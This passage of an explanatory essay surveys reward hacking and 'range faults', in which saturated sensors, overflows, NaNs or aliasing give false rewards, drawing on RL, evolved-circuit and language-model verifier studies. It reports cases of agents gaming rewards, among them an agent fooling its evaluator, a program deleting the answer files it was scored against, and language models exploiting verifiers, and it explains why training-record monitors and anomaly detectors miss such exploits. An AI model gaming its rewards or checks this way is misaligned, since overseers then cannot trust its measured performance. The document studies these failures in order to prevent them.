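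Zhang and colleagues want a more accurate reward at the top of the scale, while Fu and colleagues flatten it there. Either approach can be right. A ceiling discards useful information if high scores still track quality, but if they mostly reflect the reward model's errors, it loses little information and removes the incentive to exploit those errors.

The learning signal can also disappear altogether. GRPO calculates the advantage of each answer, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

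advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If seven of eight answers are correct and score 1, each correct answer has an advantage of about 0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65. If all eight are correct, the formula gives 0/0. Programs usually avoid a NaN by adding a small constant to the standard deviation, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

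In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two language models only on mathematics problems that the original model had answered correctly eight times out of eight. Ordinary GRPO raised the smaller model's average score on eight benchmarks from 28.15 to 28.93 and the larger model's from 35.76 to 38.74. Some signal probably remained because the models still made occasional mistakes. A model that is right 95% of the time gets eight correct answers in a row only about two times in three.

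The best remedy tested was to ask the model for two deliberately wrong answers in each group of eight, which raised the scores to 31.53 and 41.22. Adding imaginary zero scores to the group, without any actual wrong answers, also produced nonzero advantages. With three such zeros, the smaller model improved to 30.70, but the larger one reached only 35.87, well below ordinary GRPO. The zeros reinforced all the correct answers equally and provided no information about what makes an answer wrong.

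### An agent that satisfied its needs

A ceiling limits how much an agent can gain by exploiting a reward, so it might seem to make the reward safe. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this idea with a homeostatic reward, which an agent receives for keeping a variable near a set point. The agents learned with PPO in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8x8, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridorS3R1, it has to use a key to get to a ball and pick it up.

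Each agent had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. The total drive D was the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the reward was the reduction in D:

reward(t) = D(t) − D(t + 1)

As with the changes in an Atari score, the intermediate values cancel, so the total is the starting drive minus the final drive. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5^2 = 0.75, and the final drive can't be negative, so no agent can earn more than 0.75 from its needs in one episode. Solving the task earns a separate reward of up to 1, with faster solutions earning more. A typical shortest solution of DoorKey takes 17 of the 640 available steps and earns about 0.98.

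Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. The table shows how many of 20 training runs in each setting learned to solve the task. "Normalisation" here means rescaling the learning signal within each batch of experience.

| Task, growth of needs per step, normalisation | Task reward only | With needs | With needs and reset action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160, on | 11 | 20 | 1 |
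| DoorKey, 1/160, off | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, on | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, off | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160, on | 20 | 20 | 0 |

In DoorKey, only 2 of 80 runs succeeded with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The needs helped most DoorKey agents learn, but with normalisation on, a resettable set of needs was worse than no needs at all. (The task-only runs do not depend on the growth rate, so their results appear twice.)

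The failing agents could have earned more reward by also solving the task. An agent that never solves the task can earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer calculated that an agent could earn at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled DoorKey layouts by using the reset once or twice and also solving the task. In replays, the trained DoorKey agents typically collected 93% to 96% of the 0.75 available from their needs but rarely earned anything for the task.

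The agents pressed the reset button on 6% to 27% of steps in DoorKey, compared with about 14% for random choice among the seven actions, and their choices remained nearly random overall. Metoyer suggests that almost random behaviour already kept the needs low, so the agents had little to gain by reducing them further, and that the frequent small rewards masked the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

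Penalizing use of the reset led the learner to complete the task again. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at the higher penalty. The results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses set down in advance, including this one.

The experiments used two simple worlds and essentially one configuration of one learning algorithm. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random exploration, which could matter because the failed agents behaved almost randomly. The experiments are too narrow to show how often bounded rewards fail in this way, but they show that a cap below the value of the task does not guarantee that an agent will learn the task.

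### Lost ranking, lost signal and false reward

Three different problems can produce a reward at its ceiling. Suppose that a learner makes four attempts and the highest possible reward is 10:

| Problem | True rewards | Observed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Lost ranking | 4, 8, 12, 20 | 4, 8, 10, 10 |
| Lost learning signal | 12, 14, 16, 20 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| False reward | 4, 8, 9, 0 | 4, 8, 9, 10 |

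When ranking is lost, the learner can still improve on its worst attempts but cannot tell a 12 from a 20. When the signal is lost, a method that compares attempts with one another learns nothing from them. The ceiling alone does not make a worse attempt score higher than a better one in either case, but adding up clipped rewards can, as with the ten small prizes.

A false reward makes a bad attempt look good, so the learner will repeat it. A ceiling on the measurement can cause this problem, as when the kiln's sensor reported the target temperature while the kiln was 400 °C too hot. A ceiling on the reward doesn't cause it by itself.

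The problems also need different remedies. Raising the ceiling or rescaling the rewards can restore a lost ranking, and harder tasks or informative wrong answers can restore a lost signal. None of these remedies corrects a false reward, and a higher ceiling may make it larger. For example, if Open-R1 had given its default full marks to only some of the answers to a question, GRPO would have reinforced those answers.

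## Has any agent earned reward by saturating a physical sensor?

Nobody appears to have published a clear first-hand account of a trained controller that earned reward by saturating a real sensor. The kiln whose sensor stops at 1,000 °C is an invented example. The lack of published cases is more certain for robots and evolved circuits than for factories and heating systems, because collections of AI exploits draw mostly on games, simulations and robots.

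### How a sensor reaches its limit

A typical electronic sensor has three parts. A sensing element turns force, heat or light into a small voltage, an amplifier enlarges the voltage, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns it into a whole number. Each part has a limit. The element may bend until it meets a mechanical stop, the amplifier can't put out more voltage than its power supply provides, and the converter has a largest number it can output.

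*This ain’t your dose* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2016) describes an 8-bit converter in a hospital infusion pump that turns 0 to 5 volts into the numbers 0 to 255, in steps of about 0.02 volts. Suppose a force sensor uses the same kind of converter, and its amplifier puts out 0.05 volts per newton (N). At 100 N the converter receives 5 volts and outputs 255. At 400 N it would still output 255, even if the amplifier could put out the required 20 volts.

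A tougher sensing element would not extend the range, because the other parts would still saturate at 100 N. Cutting the amplification to a quarter would extend it to 400 N, but the smallest difference the sensor can register would grow from about 0.4 N to 1.6 N. A designer who expects gentle forces therefore has a good reason to choose the narrower range. Some industrial sensors reserve part of their signal range for reporting faults, but on this sensor a reading of 255 can mean 100 N or any larger force.

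### A robot that presses too hard

Suppose a robot with this sensor learns to sand a table. When it presses with a force of F newtons, it earns 2√F points for the wood it removes and loses 0.2 points per newton, a penalty meant to protect the table. Because the penalty depends on the sensor's reading, the robot loses the same 20 points at 400 N as at 100 N.

| Force (N) | Reading (N) | Points for sanding | Penalty | Observed reward | True reward |
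|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 225 | 100 | 30 | 20 | 10 | −15 |
| 400 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 | −40 |

The best force is 25 N, but the observed reward is four times as high at 400 N. The robot may not discover this, because the observed reward falls between 25 and 100 N and does not exceed 5 again until the force passes about 156 N. A learner that starts with a small force and changes it gradually will probably settle at 25 N. One that tries a much larger force, or starts above 100 N, will find that pressing harder always increases the observed reward.

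Researchers train real robots with rewards based on sensor readings. In *Extending Policy from One-Shot Learning through Coaching* (2019), a robot learns to scoop using a reward that depends on measured force. In *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* (2020), Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues trained a real robot arm to grasp and lift objects, and to catch a ball in a cup, using extra rewards computed directly from raw sensor readings.

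### Blind spots and blocked views

In the nearest anecdote from a real robot, a Roomba owner who posts as Custard Smingleigh connected the vacuum cleaner to a neural network that earned reward for speed and lost reward when the bumper sensors registered a collision. According to the public list *Specification Gaming Examples*, the Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers at the back.

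As with the sanding robot, the penalty stopped tracking the damage, but the Roomba's bumper sensors never went past their limits. The collisions happened at the back, where the Roomba had no bumper sensors. It would need another sensor there, while the sanding robot needs one with a wider range. The only source for the Roomba story is a tweet, which doesn't give the training time or how often the robot hit things.

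Other robots on the list exploited their rewards while their sensors worked normally. A Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track avoided a curve by reversing along a straight section, alternating left and right turns. A robot arm meant to push an object onto a marker was rewarded by a classifier, a program that estimated from images whether the task was done. The arm moved in a way that was absent from the classifier's training data, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0. The overflows on the list, such as those involving Feldt's aircraft and a running creature that moved too fast for its simulator, happened in software.

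DeepMind (2020) describes an agent that was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled its human evaluator by hovering between the object and the camera. This is closer to blinding a sensor, but the camera correctly showed what was in front of it, and the person misjudged the distance.

### People who saturate sensors on purpose

Security researchers have caused errors in a real controller by saturating its sensor. Some infusion pumps count the drops of medicine falling through a tube by shining infrared light across it, since each drop briefly dims the light. Park and colleagues shone extra infrared light at the receiver until it saturated and could no longer detect the drops. The pump sped up to compensate, delivering up to 3.33 times the intended amount over ten minutes. Neither of the two pump models they tested checked for saturation.

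The pumps followed fixed rules and weren't learning from a reward. If a learning controller were penalized for every drop above the prescribed number, a saturated receiver would remove the penalty, but the controller would still need some way to shine a light at it. Unlike an attacker, who can bring a lamp, a learner can only use what its own actions affect. The sanding robot is the more plausible case because it can saturate the force sensor with its own arm.

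An attack can falsify a sensor's readings without saturating it. In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues used radio interference to shift the temperature readings in an infant incubator, which then heated or cooled itself to dangerous temperatures without setting off its temperature alarms. The interference made the amplifier add a steady error to the signal. The false readings looked like ordinary temperatures, so a range check might not have caught them.

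### Thompson's circuit

Evolved electronics offer better-documented surprises on physical hardware. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit could use 100 of the chip's logic cells but no clock. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, far faster than the tones, which repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second. A computer tested each generation's 50 circuits on the real chip, using ten half-second tones per circuit. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

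Only 32 cells contributed to the result. Some of them had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held their outputs constant. They may have affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked over the 10 °C temperature range that occurred during evolution, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows.

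The circuit also depended on where it was placed. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, writes that it failed on another chip or in another area of the same chip. Thompson reports a milder effect for a move within the chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

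The circuit distinguished the tones as intended, although it used unintended physical effects to do so. It deserved its high score, and no reading of its output voltage was out of range. A designer who wanted a circuit that works on any chip would need to test it on several.

Thompson's experiment does contain a small case of false reward from a physical instrument, though. A circuit that copies its input to its output should score zero, because both tones are high half the time, so their average voltage is the same. But the measuring circuit responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Thompson's calibration constants imply that it read about 0.7% higher for the slow tone, which would have given the copying circuit about a third of 1% of a perfect circuit's score.

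This was enough to matter because no circuit in the first generation could do the task. Thompson found that without the calibration, evolution got stuck on circuits that copied the input. The error occurred at ordinary voltages, so extending the instrument's range would not have removed it.

### The evolved radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from ten transistors. Because a random circuit is very unlikely to oscillate, Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

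Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. These signals were steady enough to pass because the test lasted only two milliseconds.

The instrument that measured frequency had an output range of 0 to 6 volts, and the target frequency corresponded to 3 volts. It needed an input of at least 10 millivolts, and the radio circuits typically produced 10 to 50. There is no sign that the circuits violated either limit. The reward was false because the test could not distinguish a circuit that generates a signal from one that picks it up, and it rewarded amplification.

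An earlier circuit of Layzell's worked only when connected to the measuring equipment. It was supposed to turn a high voltage into a low one and vice versa, and it did so almost perfectly until someone unplugged the oscilloscope that displayed its output. Evolution had left the circuit without its normal connection to 0 volts, and current was flowing through the oscilloscope instead. The voltage readings themselves were correct.

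### Oscillators that were too fast for the measurement

The closest hardware case involves a limit on how often an instrument takes a reading. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that circuits evolved on real chips met their frequency goal by "aliasing" a harmonic (a whole-number multiple) of the target frequency.

Aliasing occurs when a signal changes too fast for an instrument's reading rate. Suppose an instrument takes 10,000 readings per second and the target is 1 kHz. A 1 kHz signal completes a tenth of a cycle between readings. An 11 kHz signal completes one and a tenth cycles, so each reading finds it at the same point in its cycle as the 1 kHz signal, and the two look identical. The instrument can only be trusted for frequencies below half its reading rate, which here is 5 kHz.

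If the circuit was meant to oscillate at the target frequency itself, the high score was false and came from a frequency outside the measuring range. Aliasing is more like counter rollover than saturation, because the reading returns to an ordinary value. Bird and Layzell used their frequency-measuring instrument partly to prevent this error.

### Why there might be no clear case

Learners get far fewer attempts on real machines than in simulation. Each of Feldt's runs involved five million simulated landings, which would take a real machine almost five years at 30 seconds each. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that large-scale random exploration is generally impractical on real robots because they are slow, wear out, need costly resets and can be dangerous. If one random attempt in 100,000 triggers an exploit, five million attempts will trigger it about 50 times, while a robot that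 makes 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of triggering it.

The evolved circuits fit this explanation. Thompson's experiment ran about 250,000 tests in two to three weeks, and no configuration could damage the chip, so the search could test any of them. Strange solutions did turn up when trials on physical hardware were quick and safe.

Many robots also learn in simulation. The robot in *Find the Fruit* (2025), which pushes leaves and stems aside to uncover fruit, uses a policy trained in simulation, with no further training on the real machine. A real sensor therefore can't corrupt its training reward. The robot's motors did saturate, however. On a stiff plant they often reached their limits and couldn't complete the movement, so the robot failed more often.

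Safety limits can prevent an exploit. If the sanding robot stops whenever the force exceeds 150 N, it can never earn more by pressing hard than by pressing at 25 N. But the limit needs its own sensor, because the saturated one never reads above 100 N and so would never trigger the stop.

Under-reporting, which Feldt remarked on in 2002, is also likely. Lehman and colleagues write that most surprising results in digital evolution have gone unpublished. But under-reporting can't fully explain the gap, because it affects simulations too, and many exploits from simulations have been published.

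Saturation is also harder to notice on a real machine. In a simulation, a researcher can look up the true force. On the real sanding robot, the log would show a steady 100 N and a rising reward, and the researcher would need a second force sensor to detect the other 300 N. Without one, a laboratory might blame the ruined table on soft wood. Bird and Layzell likewise discovered their radios by examining the circuits with a separate instrument, an oscilloscope.

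## Why does optimisation find out-of-range readings, and are they a class of their own?

Trials on real machines are slow, but a search in software can try tens of thousands of candidates, so it will probably find even a very rare fault.

### The odds of finding a rare fault

Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 triggers a false top score. If a search draws its candidates at random, the chance that at least one of n candidates triggers it is

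1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

| Candidates | Chance of at least one false top score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |
| 200,000 | more than 99.9999% |

Someone who tries 100 candidates by hand will probably see nothing wrong. Each of Feldt's runs on the aircraft brake was as large as the last search in the table. A search over 50,000 candidates has less than a 1% chance of hitting the fault only if the fault affects fewer than about one candidate in five million.

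Real searches don't draw at random, which can raise or lower the odds of finding an out-of-range reading. Evolved programs resemble their parents, so 50,000 of them are less varied than 50,000 random ones. But a search also moves towards higher scores, which can lead it to an instrument's limit. Rewarding a kernel for speed, for example, pushes its running time towards the shortest interval the timer can register.

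A single false top score can be enough to mislead a search, because selection depends on a candidate's rank, not on how common it is. A search that keeps only its best candidate will keep the false one, and Feldt's tournaments could spread one such program through the population in a few generations. Reinforcement learning usually changes behaviour more gradually. If each training round doubles the odds of the false behaviour, its share of attempts rises from 0.01% to about 9% after 10 rounds, 62% after 14 and 99% after 20.

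A top score is also more likely to be false when the task is harder. With the same fault, about 99% of top scores are false if one candidate in a million deserves the top score, but only about 1% are false if one in 100 does. Feldt was therefore right to be suspicious of his near-perfect programs.

### False passes that earn the same as correct answers

Many verifiers for language models return only a pass or a fail, so a false pass earns no more than a correct answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses when false passes spread in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with such verifiers. It assumes that the verifier stays the same throughout training and accepts every correct answer, and it treats training as a smooth climb in the acceptance rate, without the randomness of real samples.

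The acceptance rate can rise while the model gets worse. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of answers at first and 70% later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The model's true success rate then falls from 45% to 42%.

Moya and colleagues derive a condition for this share, q, to grow:

leakage + q × d² > 0

Here d is the distance between two changes to the model's parameters, one that promotes false passes and one that promotes correct answers. Leakage is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour false passes over correct answers. The other term is never negative, and for a fixed d it grows with q, so the spread of false passes can make further spread more likely.

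Suppose a model chooses among one correct answer, one false pass and one rejected answer, with a separate parameter for each. Leakage is then −1 and d² is 2, so q grows only if it is already above one half. A rare false pass therefore won't displace correct answers that the model gives more often, but it can take over on a problem the model almost never solves, where it may be the only success during training. In a real language model, many answers share the same parameters, so leakage can be positive and a rare false pass may spread anyway.

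Learners don't always find the faults available to them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploitable verifier. Although the problem descriptions contained hints about the exploits, two Qwen 3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the exploitable verifier's rewards and a secure verifier's grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Some of that gap came from genuine attempts that were faulty but passed weak tests.

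EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The figure of one in 10,000 above therefore depends on what the learner tends to try as well as on the fault. A language model that has learned to write ordinary code may produce an exploit far less often than assembling programs from random pieces would.

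### What the training record can reveal

Moya and colleagues also ask whether a monitor could detect false passes from the training record. They give the monitor every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter value, but no other information about correctness. Training would produce the same record whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, because only the verdicts affect it. The monitor would therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases.

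Everitt and colleagues used a similar argument for their impossibility result, which assumes that every pattern of true rewards and every pattern of corruption is possible. Knowing an instrument's limits removes some of those possibilities. With the sanding robot's force sensor, for example, a reading of 60 newtons is trustworthy and only a reading of 100 is in doubt. To use this knowledge, a monitor needs the reading itself, not just a record of passes and fails.

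Limiting the possible corruption does not always help enough. Everitt and colleagues call their model a corrupt reward Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states, actions that move the learner between them, true rewards from 0 to 1 and a corruption function. They then add some helpful assumptions:

- only a limited number of states are corrupt;
- the learner can reach every state and stay there;
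- high true rewards are common.

Even so, they construct sets of possible worlds in which a learner that maximises observed reward does almost as badly as possible. A learner that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise true reward does no better. If 100 states might be corrupt and at least two can be, both learners can lose 0.99 points per step out of a maximum of 1. The better-informed learner still can't tell which states are corrupt, so it chooses the one that looks best, which in the worst case is corrupt.

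A quantilising learner can reduce the damage by picking at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, rather than always choosing the highest. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 states are corrupt and the rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1. About 316 states then have a reward of at least 0.968. Even if these include all 10 corrupt states, a random choice among them is uncorrupted about 97% of the time, and the average loss is at most about 0.06. But this depends on accurate high rewards being common. On the hard task above, where false top scores outnumber real ones by 100 to 1, a random choice among the top scores would be wrong 99% of the time.

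Another remedy is to let the learner find out a state's reward from other states. Everitt and colleagues suggest that their robot could ask a person in the kitchen about the value of standing in the shower. They prove that a learner can work out all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is now the largest possible number of corrupt states. With one corrupt state, observations from three states are enough for a majority vote.

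This works when the corruption depends on where the learner is, as it does in the shower, but a range fault usually depends on the quantity being measured. A hundred sensors that stop at 100 newtons will all read 100 newtons when the force is 400, so the majority will be wrong, and the vote needs instruments with different limits.

### Measures that fail at extremes

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

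- regressional: choosing the highest measurements also selects for errors that happen to raise them;
- extremal: selection leads to conditions in which the measure no longer tracks the goal in the usual way;
- causal: an intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal;
- adversarial: someone with different goals takes advantage of the measure.

Range faults fit best in the extremal category. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they involve a sharp change in behaviour that typical outputs don't reveal.

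Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two types. In one, the measure is a simplified formula that becomes less accurate far from the data behind it. In the other, a "change in regime", the relationship itself changes at some value a of the measure:

goal = measure + x, if the measure is at most a

goal = measure + y, if the measure is above a

Let a = 100, x = 0 and y = −50. A candidate that measures 95 is worth 95, but one that measures 105 is worth only 55. Manheim and Garrabrant assume that a designer keeps every candidate above some threshold. If the threshold is 80, the designer keeps some candidates that measure below 100 and some that measure above it. If the threshold is above 100, the old relationship fails for every candidate kept.

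One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design range. Suppose an engineer wants the windiest site for a turbine that can survive gusts of 60 metres per second, but the wind gauge stops at 50. The gauge would record gusts of 80 as 50, so a site with such gusts would pass the safety check, and a search for strong average winds could easily favour it.

This simple model doesn't cover every way an instrument can fail. Above a saturated sensor's limit, there is no fixed correction y, because many true values produce the same reading. When a counter rolls over, the reading may not be extreme. Looking for extreme readings would miss the warehouse robot's rollover to 0, even though the number of boxes on the floor is extreme.

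### Rare errors of enormous size

A clipped sensor can return at most the top of its scale, but an overflow or a near-zero time can produce a score in the millions. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how very large errors affect a common safeguard in language model training, a penalty on the KL divergence. This divergence measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from the original model's. The penalty is meant to keep the model close enough to the original that it won't find the reward's worst errors.

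This hope can fail if rewards are heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Suppose that the original model exceeds a reward of t with probability q, and training raises this probability to p. If nothing else changes, the divergence is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If p = 1/t, the additional large rewards add at least about 1 to the average. The table shows the resulting divergence when q is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e^(−t) (light-tailed).

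| Reward exceeded (t) | New probability (p) | Cost with heavy tail | Cost with light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000027 | 1.0 |

With a heavy tail, a model can make the same gain in average reward while barely changing from the original, if the gain comes from rarer and larger rewards. Kwa and colleagues prove that some model can therefore reach any average reward while staying as close to the original as required. If the large rewards are errors, that model may be no more useful than the original. The proof assumes that the original model's average reward is finite and that the reward depends only on the finished text, but not that the errors are independent of the true reward. It shows only that such a model exists, and training may not find it.

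They also prove that weakening the penalty increases the true reward without limit if the errors and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Heavy and light tails differ in a similar way when a simple threshold replaces the penalty. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, candidates above a very high threshold are on average no better than unselected ones.

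Every number format has a largest finite value, so no computer can produce a strictly heavy-tailed reward, but that value can be large enough to cause the same problem. Suppose one answer in a million triggers an overflow that registers as a reward of a billion. Doubling the frequency of such answers adds 1,000 to the average reward and only about 0.0000004 to the divergence. Bounding the reward prevents this, though Kwa and colleagues warn that a bound can be harmful when the true rewards are heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading shares.

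Tests of two reward models found mostly light tails. A search for text that would get extreme rewards from one of them reached only about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary answers. Using that text in 1% of answers would have increased divergence by about 13 and the average reward by only about 0.02. Both models were learned networks, so the tests provide little evidence about a scoring program that can divide by zero.

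The assumption of independence is especially doubtful for range faults. The kiln's sensor is accurate until the kiln overheats, so the sensor's largest errors coincide with the kiln's worst results. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish between a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, and a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the difference between the measure and the goal.

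Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and true value are independent. In one of their examples, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the true value is smallest. In one version of it, the true value averages 1 overall but about 0.0001 among candidates that measure more than 100, so selecting for high measurements picks the worst candidates. But when error and true value are jointly normal and the true value varies more than the error, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that selecting for a higher measurement continues to increase the true value.

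### Reasons to treat range faults as a class

One can describe a range fault without knowing the task. A five-digit counter rolls over after 99,999 whether it counts points in a game or boxes in a warehouse. Recognising the fault in the boat race that Everitt and colleagues discuss, however, requires knowing that the designers wanted the boat to finish the course.

Designers can also find the limits before training starts, from a sensor's data sheet or the definition of a number format. This is useful because information about errors has to come from outside the reward. Most other kinds of reward hacking are harder to list in advance, because they depend on behaviour that nobody has thought of yet.

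The third reason, that one kind of check applies to the whole class, is only partly true. A range check on the reading misses a counter that has rolled over to an ordinary value. Catching the rollover requires a wider counter or a check before the number enters the counter. Each check compares a quantity with the limits of whatever will measure or store it, but the checks have to happen in different places.

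### Reasons to use the existing categories

The strongest objection to treating these faults as a class of their own is that most of them are ordinary programming errors. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, already has entries for integer overflow or wraparound (CWE-190), division by zero (CWE-369) and failing open (CWE-636). A programmer can look for these errors without any theory of reward. The catalogue's entry for integer underflow (CWE-191), however, covers integers that fall below their minimum, not tiny numbers that round to zero.

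These entries describe the mistake and its possible consequences for a program, but not whether a learner would benefit from it. The Asterix rollover punishes good play, but the same kind of weakness rewards bad behaviour when the rollover erases a penalty. A reward designer has to trace the wrong number through the scoring rule to see which will happen.

Existing collections of AI exploits also have categories that cover range faults. Lehman and colleagues sorted 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, unintended debugging, solutions that exceeded expectations and convergence with biology. They put Feldt's brakes under unintended debugging, along with Q*bert and Sims's twitching swimmers. That group covers any exploited bug in a simulation or in hardware, including bugs unrelated to numeric range, such as one that let game characters walk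 up vertical walls.

One case in the group of misspecified fitness functions could count as a range fault. William Punch and some physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and evolution put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists had carefully tested their formula for the forces between atoms, but evidently not at a distance of zero. Another case in the group is a lens system that scored twice as well as earlier designs but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. The calculation in that case may well have been right, and the designers had not ruled out enormous lenses.

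A more recent scheme splits range faults up. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, use six categories, at least three of which could contain them:

| Category | Relevant example in the scheme | Possible range fault |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation patterns | Exploits of boundary conditions | Overflow in a simulator |
| Reward tampering | Exploits of bugs in the reward calculation | NaN that escapes a penalty |
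| Wireheading | Manipulation of a robot's sensors | Saturated force sensor |

The other three are specification gaming, proxy optimisation and objective misalignment. A fault's category matters in practice because Shihab and colleagues use a different detector for each one. The detector for exploitation patterns flags unusually high or low scores. If the middle half of the scores lies between 40 and 60, the upper limit is 120, so the detector would catch a false score of a million but not a false 100 on a test marked out of 100. The wireheading detector checks for unauthorised access to the reward code and for changes in the reward signal that the code can't explain. A robot that presses too hard on its force sensor would not trigger it, because the reward code runs as written.

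Manheim and Garrabrant's "change in regime" is the closest existing category, but it is broader because it includes real changes in the world as well as measurement errors. In their example, the relationship between wind speed and height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere, a problem that would remain even with an accurate wind gauge.

### A definition

A range fault occurs when a quantity used to calculate the reward goes past a limit of the instrument, and the calculation treats the resulting wrong or undefined reading as valid. A designer must be able to state the limit before training and without describing the task, as with the largest number a counter can hold or the rule against dividing by zero. A range exploit is behaviour that optimisation favours because a range fault raises its observed reward.

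A case is a range exploit if the extra reward would disappear, under the same scoring rule, with an instrument that measured the same quantity without the limit or reported that the quantity had no value.

| Case | Limit passed | Range fault? | Range exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldt's brakes | Calculation with no defined result | Yes | Yes |
| Oscillators that alias | Half the instrument's reading rate | Yes | Yes, if they missed the intended frequency |
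| Asterix | Largest score the counter can show | Yes | No, the reward falls |
| Therac-25 | Largest number in one byte | Yes, in a safety check | No, nothing was learning |
| Work on a second GPU stream | None | No | No |
| Circles that overlap within a tolerance | None | No | No |

The circles are excluded because the verifier could measure their overlap accurately and its rule allowed it, so a better instrument would give the same result.

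A counter can pass its limit without the reward depending on a wrong reading, as happened in Q*bert. According to Lehman and colleagues, the exploit made the game's five-digit counter roll over many times. But the game really awarded the points.

### Four look-alikes

Lehman and colleagues describe a project using GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, in which the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. These used almost no processor time, so the measurement was correct. The designers wanted to prevent programs from running for too long, but they had measured processor time instead of elapsed time. This is not a range fault, and a more precise timer would not have helped.

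In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave every program a perfect score because of how it handled missing files. This closely resembles a NaN that earns a perfect score, since in both cases there is no valid result and the test counts that as success. But the definition excludes this case, because the program removed the standard of comparison and no quantity went past a limit.

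This exclusion is the hardest to justify, because a verifier that fails closed would stop both the missing file and the NaN. Someone choosing a defence may therefore do better to group them. The difference matters more when a designer is looking for faults in advance, because a list of number formats and sensor limits would lead them to the NaN but not to the deleted files.

The third look-alike comes from a 1997 student competition in which programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entrant used an evolved neural network whose move encoding let it choose squares extremely far away. Evolution favoured playing such a move right away, which won many games because the opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the game.

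A number exceeded a limit unrelated to the rules of the game, but the limit was in the opponents' programs, not in the referee's program that decided who had won. The referee correctly recorded that the other program had crashed. If the referee's program had run out of memory and awarded the win by default, the case would be much closer to a range exploit.

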